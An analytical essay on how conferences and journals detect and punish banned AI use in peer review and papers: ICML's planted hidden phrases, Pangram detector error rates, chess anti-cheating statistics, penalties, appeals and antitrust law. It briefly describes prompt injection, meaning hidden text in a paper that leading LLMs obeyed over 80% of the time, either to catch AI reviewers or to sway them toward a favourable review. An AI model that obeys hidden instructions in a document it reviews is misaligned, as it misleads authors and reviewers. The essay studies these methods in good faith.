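Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on them. The other 108 were not the reciprocal reviewer for any paper still under consideration, so their penalty for the same offence was much lighter.

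The 795 flagged reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. This is only a minimum for how many reviewers broke the rule, partly because the 795 came only from reviewers under the ban, while the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of LLMs. If half of all reviews had been under the ban, for example, the 795 would be 2% of those.

The method also misses many cases. In experiments shortly before the submission deadline, most leading LLMs followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always. The hidden text was publicly known for almost the entire review period, and some banned uses leave no trace in a review. Agarwal and colleagues thought they might have caught only some of the most careless offenders.

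Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, reported a much higher figure. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives the results of running its software on the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. The true rate at ICML may have been well below 21%, because ICLR's reviewers had not promised to avoid LLMs and people who accept a ban probably use them less. But a rate as low as 1% would be surprising.

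In the deterrence condition, ICML had only a modest chance of catching an offender (p), but its chance of punishing someone innocent (q) was practically zero, so it could impose a heavy penalty with little risk to honest reviewers. The planted phrases cannot show whether an LLM formed the opinions in a review or only edited the sentences, but a complete ban prohibits both.

ICML could plant phrases because it controlled the file that reviewers received. Authors write their own files, so a conference needs other evidence to tell whether AI wrote a submission.

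### Pangram at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another leading AI conference, has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. For 2026, the track's chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves. Authors could use AI in their research, but in the text only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs then ran Pangram on the 969 submissions (NeurIPS, 2026).

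Pangram divides a paper into windows, passages of about 250 to 350 words. For each window, it calculates a probability that the text contains AI writing, and it flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged, so a paper with 18 of its 20 windows flagged scores 90%. A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, not that AI wrote every word.

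In the first run, 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs had expected far fewer, and checked whether Pangram was mistaking argumentative prose for AI writing. They ran it on 159 papers accepted in 2022 by FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. All were written before ChatGPT's release, and none reached 50%. The share of NeurIPS position papers scoring at least 90% also rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026, which is hard to explain without a large rise in AI use.

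The chairs also worried that Pangram might flag a whole 300-word window when AI had written only a few sentences of it. They ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

Smaller windows give a detector less text to analyze, so some of the fall came from the detector missing real AI writing. The chairs tested this by having ChatGPT write ten position papers. All ten scored 100% with the usual windows, but only seven reached 90% with the smaller ones. If the 42.7% had all been written entirely by AI, losing three in ten would have left about 30% above the threshold. The actual figure was less than half that, which suggests that many of these papers mixed human and AI writing, though ten test papers are too few to be sure.

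The chairs used the stricter scores and combined them with other evidence:

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
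| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence of human writing | 123 |

In total the chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and asked the authors of another 123 for evidence.

A high score on a second paper by the same author adds little evidence, because if Pangram misreads an author's style once, it will probably do so again. Under the rule for papers scoring 50% or more, someone who used no AI and truthfully said so could also lose a paper at a score that would have brought no penalty if they had declared some copy-editing. The rule makes sense only if Pangram almost never gives a human-written paper a score of 50% or more. The 2022 papers support that, but there were only 159 of them.

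### How well the chairs could know the error rate

The chairs' comparison found no errors in 159 papers, but a sample that size would still contain no errors about one time in twenty if Pangram wrongly gave a high score to 1.9% of human papers. The chairs cited audits that put the false positive rate below 0.1%, but their own comparison could not distinguish 0.1% from nearly 2%. It also used the usual windows, whereas the rejections relied on the smaller ones.

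The chairs tested whether Pangram flags AI use that the rule allows, which the 2022 papers cannot show. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 change it in twelve ways, from correcting the spelling to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden changes and none of the permitted ones. When GPT-5.5 finished a passage that a person had started, Pangram never flagged it if AI had written 20% or less.

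These results are encouraging, but the chairs acknowledged that they had only ten samples. If Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of copy-edited passages, it would still clear all ten about one time in eighteen. A few wrongly flagged windows would not usually get a paper rejected, since most rejections required a score of at least 80%. But an author who copy-edits one page with AI will probably copy-edit the others the same way, so if Pangram wrongly flags one window, it may well wrongly flag most of them.

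In a larger experiment, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of Pangram on 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the 306 written between 2013 and 2015, but it flagged 64% of those same abstracts after Google's Gemini had polished them. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 80% of the polished versions.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes further than correcting the grammar. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of AI detection in scientific text, also found that the extent of the editing matters a great deal. One detector designed to recognise AI editing flagged 65% of passages after major polishing and 13% after minor polishing. An author has no way of knowing how much editing will cause a detector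 to flag a passage.

Critics can also point to differences between fields. Among the unaltered recent abstracts in Karr and colleagues' sample, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry but 24% in political science and 27% in theology. Political scientists may use AI more, and Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts in any field, so the gap does not prove that it misreads argumentative prose. But position papers are closer to political science than to chemistry, so a low error rate on chemistry papers is weak evidence of a low error rate on position papers. Very few tests have used papers like those the chairs were judging.

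### What a flag is supposed to prove

Even a perfect detector would not tell the chairs everything they wanted to know. Jessica, in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, divides authors into three types. Type A authors do their own thinking and much of the writing. Type B authors leave much of both to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A detector flags types B and C alike, so the chance that a flagged paper came from type B is roughly

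p(B) / (p(B) + p(C))

where p(B) and p(C) are the shares of each type among all authors. If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, the chance is two-thirds. Suppose the organisers want to keep out only type B, and think that rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as letting in a bad one. They should then reject a flagged paper only if the chance that it came from type B is above two-thirds, so this case is exactly on the line. If type C rises to 25%, the chance falls to 62%, and a flag alone is not enough.

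The NeurIPS rule also forbade type C, so rejecting those authors' papers was not a detection error. The chairs reasonably defended the rule by arguing that reviewers cannot tell careful users of AI from careless ones and should not have to do the extra checking. However, some of the rejected papers may have contained good ideas that their authors had thought through, and better detection would not have prevented their rejection.

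### Why the number of innocent people matters

The harm a detector does also depends on how many people obey the rule. Suppose 700 of the 969 papers complied. Pangram would wrongly flag about one of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 14 with a rate of 2%.

If Pangram also caught 200 of the 269 papers that broke the rule, the 14 it wrongly flagged would be about 7% of all those flagged. If only nine papers had broken the rule, Pangram would wrongly flag about 19 of the other 960 at the same 2% rate. Even if it caught all nine, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

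A detector that is fairly safe at a conference where many authors break the rule can therefore be quite unfair at one where few do. If a ban works and offenders become rare, a larger share of the remaining flags will be false. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean 25 wrongly flagged papers at a conference like ICML, with around 25,000 submissions.

### What independent tests have found

The best detectors now seem to wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of texts that people wrote entirely by themselves. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the version of Pangram that NeurIPS had used. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI tested the same version on 495 passages by well-known bloggers, short-story writers and scientists,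 all from before 2022. Neither Pangram nor its rival GPTZero flagged any, but another detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 older web pages.

Free tools can be much worse. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared commercial and open-source detectors on everyday writing such as restaurant reviews. The open-source tools wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written, according to BFI's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Jabarian and Imas suggest that organisations first set a limit on false positives, then find the detector that catches the most AI text within it. Pangram was the only tool they tested that met a 0.5% limit without losing accuracy.

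These studies' results on missed cases are less reassuring. Pangram caught every passage that Epoch AI had produced with a simple prompt, but it missed 10% of the AI passages that were harder to recognise, and 25% of the scientific passages among them.

Detectors can also become less accurate as new LLMs appear. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 LLMs released between 2023 and 2026 to rewrite abstracts, then trained their own detectors on the results. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually still worked on its next one, but some new models used noticeably different vocabulary. With the worst-detected new model, the detection rate fell from above 99% to 3.8%, and Pangram also missed most of the abstracts that model rewrote.

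An organiser might respond by running a separate detector for every model. When Nakajima and Mizuno tried this, the 23 detectors together caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector made some mistakes that the others did not. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of the abstracts rewritten by the newest model. A conference that wants to punish people should accept missing some offenders, since that does less harm than accusing one honest author in eight.

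### Writers using a second language

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays (Liang, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025), and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

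The likely cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. LLMs tend to write predictable sentences, and so do people with a limited vocabulary, so a detector that looks for low perplexity will confuse the two. But *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested three kinds of detectors on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. It also showed that current detectors can work well without relying on perplexity.

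Some tools still have this problem. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by second-language writers who had paid a company to edit their English. (One of the researchers works for the company.) They ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts from before 2023 and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Editing by a human professional raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

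An author who hears only that a journal "uses an AI detector" therefore knows very little about the risk. A journal should name the tool and its version, and publish its error rate on papers like the ones it receives. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero, and Karr and colleagues did not look at second-language writers separately. The good results for the leading products therefore don't show how well they work on papers by second-language writers. These writers also have more reason to polish their English with AI, and detectors often flag polished text.

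### Partly human text

Several other studies found that detectors do worst on text that is partly human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero both had very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only a plain "AI" verdict. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts also counted, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when less confident verdicts counted as well. An organiser who treats "mixed" as proof of an offence is using a far less accurate test than the one advertised.

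Turnitin, a detector that many universities use, had trouble estimating how much of the text in 81 sample essays was AI-generated. It may overstate minor use and understate heavy use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) concluded that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

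That verdict seems too harsh for the best detectors when they are used only to check whether a person wrote a text entirely alone. It is closer to right when the rule permits some AI use, as at NeurIPS, because organisers then need to know how much AI was used and for what.

People wrongly flagged by a detector also have trouble defending themselves. A plagiarism checker can show the accused the passage they supposedly copied, and ICML could point to two phrases. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that AI-text detectors cannot provide such evidence. They return a verdict and a number that nobody can check against a source. When several detectors flagged a writing sample by Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, she could only tell the client that she had written it herself. According to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI.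 What does that actually mean?* (2026), McGraw did not press the matter because the job was minor, but she later changed the way she wrote.

### How chess catches cheats

Chess officials have worked on a similar problem for longer. A phone can now play far better than any human, so secretly consulting one gives a player an enormous advantage. In 2014 a committee of FIDE, the international chess federation, recommended new procedures for reporting and investigating suspected cheats, in a report written by Deventer, Freyd and colleagues. The committee included Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist whose statistical method for detecting cheating is the only one FIDE has approved.

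Regan's method compares a player's moves with those of a chess engine, a program that finds the best moves. Strong players often choose the engine's move unaided, so the method allows for the player's rating, a number based on past results. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) list three tests. One counts how often the player chose the engine's top move, and another also counts moves that the engine scores as equally good. The last measures how much worse the player's moves were, on average, than the engine's. The method combines the results into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the player's performance and what their rating predicts.

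Suppose a player's rating predicts 200 matches with the engine in 400 positions, with a standard deviation of 10. If the player matches the engine 243 times, the z-score is (243 − 200)/10 = 4.3.

When there is no other evidence, FIDE presumes that a player cheated if their combined score is above 4.25 in online chess or 5.00 in face-to-face chess. The player must then prove otherwise. An honest player would score above 4.25 about once in 100,000 times, and above 5.00 about once in 3.5 million.

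The thresholds differ because cheating is thought to be more common online. FIDE aims for odds of about 1,000 to 1 that a player above the threshold cheated. If about one player in 100 cheats and the test catches every cheat, a threshold that one honest player in 100,000 exceeds would give those odds. With a threshold of 5.00, only one player in 3,500 would need to cheat to give the same odds. FIDE has therefore built an estimate of the number of innocent people into its rule, which the NeurIPS chairs did not do explicitly.

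Such high thresholds protect honest players, but they let many cheats escape. FIDE therefore also accepts a score of 2.50 or more in support of other evidence, such as video, the opinions of strong players or a hidden device. About one honest player in 160 will exceed 2.50 by chance. If one face-to-face player in 3,500 cheats, about 22 honest players will score that high for every cheat who does. The score alone would be a poor reason to ban someone, but it is useful if an arbiter has also found a phone in the player's pocket. Under FIDE's rules, a complaint is unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone played too well for their rating.

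*Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes a two-stage process in which officials screen players first and run the full test afterwards. A conference could likewise screen papers with a detector to decide which ones deserve a closer look. ICLR similarly used detectors to pick out suspicious papers but required concrete evidence before acting.

AI use is harder to detect in writing than in chess. FIDE forbids all outside help during a game, so its officials don't need to distinguish a little help from a lot. Chess players also have ratings based on many earlier games, but authors have no comparable score for predicting how human their next paper should look. FIDE can also say how often an honest player would exceed its threshold. Pangram's 0.75 is a software setting and does not mean the author has a 25% chance of being innocent. Tests on older human writing suggest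 that false flags are rare, but fall far short of establishing a rate of one in 3.5 million.

### Asking for a record of the writing

If authors keep a record of how they wrote a paper, organisers don't have to guess from its wording whether they used AI. Karr and colleagues recommend that anyone using a detector also look at drafts, revision histories, disclosures of AI use and the author's own explanation. The NeurIPS chairs asked for version histories of the 123 borderline papers and expect such records to become normal. The Reuters Institute reports that some writers are already looking for ways to certify their work as human before anyone accuses them of using AI.

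A version history is particularly useful when a rule allows AI copy-editing. It can show the text before and after the author used AI, so a referee can see whether the AI corrected sentences or added arguments. Innocent authors can also use it to defend themselves. If it shows that a document grew over six weeks, with whole sections rewritten and dropped, a high detector score is much weaker evidence that the author broke the rule.

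But the history shows only the writing, and an author may have got the central idea from a chatbot before typing the first line. Drafts can also contain things that authors would rather keep private, such as abandoned ideas or rude comments from a co-author. If each of 123 histories takes an hour to check, the chairs need about three working weeks to read them all.

A conference that asks for version histories should announce the requirement well before the deadline, so that authors can keep them. If it asks only after flagging a paper, it will punish authors who wrote on their own computers and saved over each draft. Medical journals required researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, because nobody can create an honest record of a plan after the fact.

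A conference could check a random sample of papers instead of using a detector. Nobody would be suspected because of their style, and second-language writers would be no more likely than anyone else to be checked. But the sample would have to be fairly large. If losing a paper is as bad as losing 200 hours of work, and using AI against the rules saves an author 40 hours, the chance of being caught has to be at least 20% to deter them. Even if the checks caught every offender in the sample, NeurIPS would have had to check about 194 of its 969 position papers, compared with the 123 for which it requested evidence.

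## Penalties, appeals and the law on exclusion

Once organisers have evidence that someone broke an AI rule, they have to choose a penalty. Penalties range from deleting a review to retracting a published paper, and the severe ones often hurt people who did nothing wrong. Those people will want to know how to appeal and what gave the organisers the authority to decide. Sometimes they can also go to court. Antitrust law, the law against agreements among competitors that restrain trade, forbids some kinds of exclusion even when the motives are good.

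### The ladder of penalties

The mildest penalties only undo the breach. ICML deleted the reviews it had caught using planted phrases, along with every other review by the worst offenders. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, still sometimes had to find new reviewers, and Agarwal and colleagues expected some reviewers whose own papers had been rejected to stop responding.

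The next penalty is rejection of a single paper. In 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) desk-rejected papers with hallucinated references. Its executive later decided that those papers had to go through the normal resubmission process, so the authors lost time but could still publish the work.

A conference can also reject everything an author has submitted. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows this for collusion, neglect of reviewing duties and prompt injection, which is hiding text in a paper to manipulate an LLM, for instance to get a favourable review. Timed bans also affect future work. In 2025 EMNLP, a conference on language processing, barred "highly irresponsible" reviewers from presenting their work there or submitting it to the next round of the ACL's shared reviewing system. arXiv's ban lasts a year.

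ICML also keeps a list of people who have broken its ethics rules, and may share it with other conferences, journals or organisations that request it for use in their own decisions. An author can take a rejected paper to another venue, but that venue may have the list. New York's diamond dealers also shared names, on a noticeboard, but a dealer could stay off it by paying the judgment within ten days. ICML's rules give no date or procedure for removing a name.

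Shaochen Zhong (2026), in *Position*, a paper about incentives for reviewers, argues that desk rejection is so harsh that organisers can use it only when the breach is extreme and the evidence indisputable. The computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers in 2025 because of their authors' conduct as reviewers, and Zhong thinks far more reviewers had done a bad job. Zhong proposes that conferences share a points system. A reviewer might earn one point for a standard review and two for an emergency one, use five to skip a reviewing duty, and lose points for minor faults.

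Organisers can impose smaller penalties on weaker evidence, because a mistake does less harm to an innocent person, but smaller penalties also deter less. If secretly using AI saves a reviewer 8 hours, and the penalty is two extra reviews that take 16 hours in total, the conference would have to catch half of all offenders to deter them. If offenders stood to lose a paper worth 200 hours of work, it would have to catch only 4%. Mild penalties therefore suit faults that anyone can see, such as a late review or a two-line one, but would do little about hidden AI use.

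### Retraction for undisclosed AI

A retraction stays on the public record permanently. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, issued new retraction guidance in September 2025. It recommends retracting papers for any form of misrepresentation, including "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

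That phrase sets no minimum. He and Bu estimated AI writing at roughly 17% in early 2025, when hardly any authors disclosed it, so an editor who followed the wording literally might have to retract about one paper in six. COPE is very unlikely to have intended that. Its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) reserve retraction for articles too flawed for readers to rely on their findings, and state that the purpose is "not to punish the authors". Undisclosed help with grammar doesn't make a trial's results less reliable, but undisclosed use of a chatbot to invent the data does. The sensible reading is that editors should retract when the undisclosed use affects whether readers can trust the paper, but the quoted words also allow a harsher one.

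Editors have milder options. Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, drew up an unofficial flowchart of COPE's advice for Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. Under that advice, editors correct small errors that do not affect the conclusions, and retract when they have clear evidence of misrepresentation or misconduct. When a concern is credible but the evidence is inconclusive, they publish an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem. A high score from an AI-text detector alone would seem to justify an expression of concern at most.

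In practice, journals seldom act on undeclared AI use. Glynn (2024) collected 768 examples of apparently undeclared AI text in the academic literature and found that journals had corrected very few of them after publication. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), the political scientist Kevin Munger describes three recent cases in which a journal required disclosure, the authors disclosed nothing or too little, and he alerted the editors. All of them declined to act, and some said they couldn't. Munger had recognised the AI text by its style, so the editors had some reason to hesitate. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) reports that editors at a COPE forum were also unsure what to do about AI use that they suspected and authors had not declared.

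### Punishing co-authors

If the 497 papers that ICML rejected had five authors each, up to about 2,000 people lost a paper because of someone else's review. Before the conference, ICML's programme chairs warned that they might also reject every other paper that shares an author with an offending paper, which ICML calls a "cascading" penalty. If an offending paper had five authors, each with three other papers, and each of those had four other authors, ICML could reject 15 more papers. Up to 60 people with no connection to the offence would then lose a paper.

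The organisers' case is that senior researchers who put their names on many papers should supervise them. ICML therefore warned group leaders that they could lose all their papers whether or not they knew about the abuse. Zhong adds a practical argument. Reviewers whom a conference has drafted care most about their own submissions, so a penalty that spares those submissions gives the organisers little leverage. A paper also has no separable shares, and nobody can reject one-fifth of it. EMNLP's chairs seriously considered a way to let the affected papers proceed, but they and the ACL's ethics committee concluded that it would break the rules on authorship. (Simply removing the offender's name, for instance, would misstate who did the work.)

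Co-authors can supervise only what they can see. ICML requires all co-authors to approve the final version of a paper, so each has a chance to notice a fake reference. But the same rules require reviewers to keep the papers they review confidential, so a co-author cannot ask to see a colleague's review or the chatbot conversation in which the colleague wrote it. It is therefore fair to hold co-authors jointly responsible for their own paper, but much harder to justify holding them responsible for a colleague's review.

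ICLR's 2026 rule rejects a paper if the co-author nominated as a reviewer is judged irresponsible, but authors can choose whom to nominate. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?*, worked out how to choose. To lose as few papers as possible on average, authors should nominate the most reliable co-author on each. But if that is the same person on every paper, one lapse gets them all rejected. Say a team has five papers and a careful member with a 2% chance of being judged irresponsible, while five others each have a 4% chance. If the team nominates the careful member every time, it loses 0.1 papers on average, with a 2% chance of losing all five. If it nominates a different one of the other five on each paper, the average loss doubles to 0.2 papers, but the chance of losing all five falls to about one in ten million, provided their lapses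 are independent.

Spreading the risk in this way protects authors if the conference rejects only the papers that nominated the offender, but not if its rules let organisers reject every paper the offender helped to write.

Organisers cannot always avoid harming innocent co-authors, even when they want to. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this for limits on how many papers a person may submit. Suppose three researchers have a limit of one paper each, and each pair has submitted a paper together, so everyone has two. A fair solution would leave each researcher with exactly one paper. But keeping only one paper leaves one researcher with none, and keeping two or more puts at least one researcher over the limit.

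Cao and colleagues suggest measuring the harm by the share of an author's papers that a conference rejects. When a joint paper is rejected, a professor with eleven submissions loses an eleventh of them, while a student may lose their only one. A conference that imposes cascading rejections could use the same measure and spare papers that are some author's only submission. But a professor could then protect each submission by adding a student with no other papers as an author.

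A better penalty for a bad review would apply to the reviewer personally. The conference could bar the reviewer from submitting the next year, which would give co-authors time to decide whether to work with them. This would be a weaker penalty for someone about to leave the field, but it would spare most of the 2,000.

### Who has to prove it

The organisers of the NeurIPS position-paper track rejected 178 papers, mostly based on detector scores, and ruled out appeals "under standard circumstances". Another 123 papers faced rejection unless their authors could show by 15 June 2026 that they had obeyed the rule.

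Those 123 sets of authors had to link to an online version of the paper with its history and point out a version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's heaviest edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added nothing of substance and that a person had checked the result. NeurIPS would also consider other well-argued evidence. The chairs argued that those who choose to use AI heavily should keep the records, because careful and careless use often look alike.

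That is a reasonable way to divide the burden among people who used AI heavily. It is less reasonable for people who didn't, because someone who never used AI has no version from just after the AI's edits. The published policy asked authors to declare their AI use and promise that they had followed the rule, but it did not tell them to save their drafts.

The refusal to hear appeals is harder to defend. An author whose paper scored between 80% and 90% could usually respond, but one whose paper scored 55% and who had declared no AI use could not, even though the second author's whole defence is that the detector is wrong. A mistaken rejection could also contribute to another, since the chairs rejected some papers scoring 80% or more partly because an author had another desk-rejected paper. Nobody could appeal against either rejection.

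Other bodies give the accused more protection. The chess federation FIDE lets players rebut even a score that almost no honest player would reach. ICLR put the burden of proof on its organisers, who needed concrete evidence before they could act. ICML's ethics rules state who will investigate a suspected breach but don't provide for an appeal. The lack of an appeal mattered little in 2026, because ICML's planted phrases made errors very unlikely. It would matter more for accusations of collusion or poor reviewing, where the evidence is less clear.

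Organisers also learn from appeals how often they are wrong. If NeurIPS had heard all 178 cases and overturned nine, the chairs would have known that at least 5% of those rejections were mistakes. If each case took an hour, the five chairs and assistant chairs could have divided them up and finished in about a week.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal, has tried something close to a hearing. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that TMLR was about to desk-reject and invited their authors to discuss them. One team withdrew its paper, one author was too busy and another missed the appointment. Shah asked the remaining seven about their notation, claims and experiments. Three of them could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol stood for, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (roughly, "AI-ghostwritten papers exposed?"), a 2026 Chinese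 news report by 机器之心. TMLR rejected all ten papers.

The editors had already decided against these papers, so the experiment can't measure how often a hearing would clear an innocent author. But it shows that a short conversation can produce evidence that a detector can't. An author who explains every step of a proof gives good evidence of understanding it, but not of having written the text without AI.

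### Carelessness and misconduct

Whether careless AI use counts as research misconduct matters because US universities must look into allegations of misconduct in research funded by federal health agencies, and a finding can end a career. The federal definition covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It excludes honest error and does not list failure to disclose AI use.

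A fake reference is a borderline case of research misconduct. Under rules revised in 2024, researchers are reckless if they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Most researchers know that chatbots invent references, so those who paste in a chatbot's bibliography without checking it look reckless. But fabrication means making up data or results, and an entry in a bibliography is arguably neither.

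*Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* argues more broadly that if AI generated the idea or analysed the data, it was part of the method, and hiding it would misrepresent the research. Readers need to know about it just as they need to know how a chemist made a new material. This argument is persuasive for ideas and analysis, but much less so for polishing, which is not part of the method in most fields.

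The opposing view is that the label does harm. Replication Index's *Is Using AI in Science Really “Research Misconduct”?* (2025) answers two critics, Guest and van Rooij, and maintains that researchers who use AI uncritically need training rather than prohibition. Times Higher Education's *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* suggests that editors step in when an author's declared process does not match the scholarship in the article. Neither approach does much for reviewers who lose time looking for papers that don't exist.

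A private body can avoid most of this dispute by imposing a penalty without calling anyone dishonest. Fake references waste reviewers' time whether the author was dishonest or rushed, so a conference can reject the paper without deciding which. Agarwal and colleagues took this approach when they announced ICML's rejections, saying they were not judging anybody's intentions. Intentions matter, though, when a penalty damages someone's reputation. ICML's list of violators would be fairer if it distinguished a reviewer who polished two paragraphs with a chatbot from an author who joined a collusion ring.

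### Who agreed to the rule

The people bound by an AI rule have rarely voted on it, except for union members, who ratify their contracts. ICML's programme chairs, whom authors do not elect, and several senior researchers came up with the idea for its reviewing rule. COPE's writing group included editors, publishers, individual members and a university and research institute member, but its chair told Retraction Watch that it does not initially involve "sleuths", the volunteers who find many of the faulty papers.

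ICML surveyed people twice and changed its rule as a result. The first survey went to 1,100 reviewers from the previous year, of whom 150 replied, and offered two policies that both allowed some use of LLMs. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option, so the organisers ran the survey of 500 others that shaped the final policies. The combined response rate was 14%. The second survey drew only 74 answers, so a result of 40% could easily be off by 11 percentage points through chance, and people who answer surveys about AI may feel more strongly than those who don't. Agarwal and colleagues reported answers about the rule and about whether reciprocity was fair, but none about whether co-authors should lose their paper over a breach.

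The rule's legitimacy came more from choice than from the surveys, because the people ICML punished had broken a promise they could have declined to make. But the choice was not entirely free, because under the reciprocity rule an author who demanded the ban also bound any co-author who reviewed. EMNLP went further in 2025 and required almost every eligible author to be available to review. Zhong calls this "a slow-acting poison", because people who can't refuse do the minimum.

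Members may accept a rule and still object to how organisers enforce it. In 2026, NeurIPS copied ICML's hidden instructions to catch reviewers who uploaded papers to chatbots. The computer scientist Sören Auer found the instructions after converting a paper to another format, assumed that the authors had planted them, and at first rejected the paper. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes his objection that organisers do not build a healthy culture "by treating your reviewers as suspects". Shah, who ran the scheme at ICML, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of AI-written reviews.

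Both may be describing the people they heard from, and nobody seems to have surveyed reviewers about it. Some reviewers whom ICML punished wrote to accept responsibility. That is better evidence of legitimacy than praise from bystanders, though Agarwal and colleagues did not report how many wrote. NeurIPS could have avoided Auer's mistake by telling reviewers in advance that it might put hidden text in papers. It would have caught fewer people, but ICML still caught hundreds with a publicly known method.

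A strict rule also burdens some researchers more than others. *The Manifold Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Science* (Amano et al., 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists and found that non-native speakers, especially early in their careers, spent considerably more effort on reading and writing papers in English. Replication Index argues that universities could in principle pay for human editors but mostly don't, so AI lowers an existing barrier. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of about 5,000 researchers, more than 90% thought it acceptable to use AI to edit or translate a paper, so most would probably reject a journal's ban on polishing.

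The NeurIPS chairs classed translation as borderline but permissible. A researcher who wrote a paper in Korean and translated it with AI could easily prove this by producing the Korean draft. But if the detector scored the English version at 90% or higher, the chairs' procedure normally gave the researcher no chance to submit that draft.

### When exclusion is illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes agreements in restraint of trade illegal in the United States, and a business injured by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

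*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) concerned an organisation much like the others in this history. Its members made women's clothes and fabrics and wanted to stop other firms from copying their designs, although such copying was legal. They refused to sell to any shop that also sold copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, many under threat. The guild sent inspectors into shops, circulated the names of those that disobeyed, fined its own members and ran tribunals with a right of appeal. The Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order for the guild to stop. It ruled that the guild could not defend the boycott by showing that copying was wrong, and objected that the guild had set itself up as a private government with its own courts.

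Generating pictures with AI is also generally legal. If the leading illustration agencies agreed not to supply any magazine that printed AI-generated pictures, they would be doing much the same thing as the guild, and a fair tribunal would not make their agreement legal. One agency could still adopt such a policy by itself.

The Court has since become less strict about expulsions. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a shop without a hearing. The Court held that this was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. It also held that the lack of a hearing did not decide the antitrust question. By the same reasoning, a fair hearing does not protect an expulsion that otherwise breaks antitrust law.

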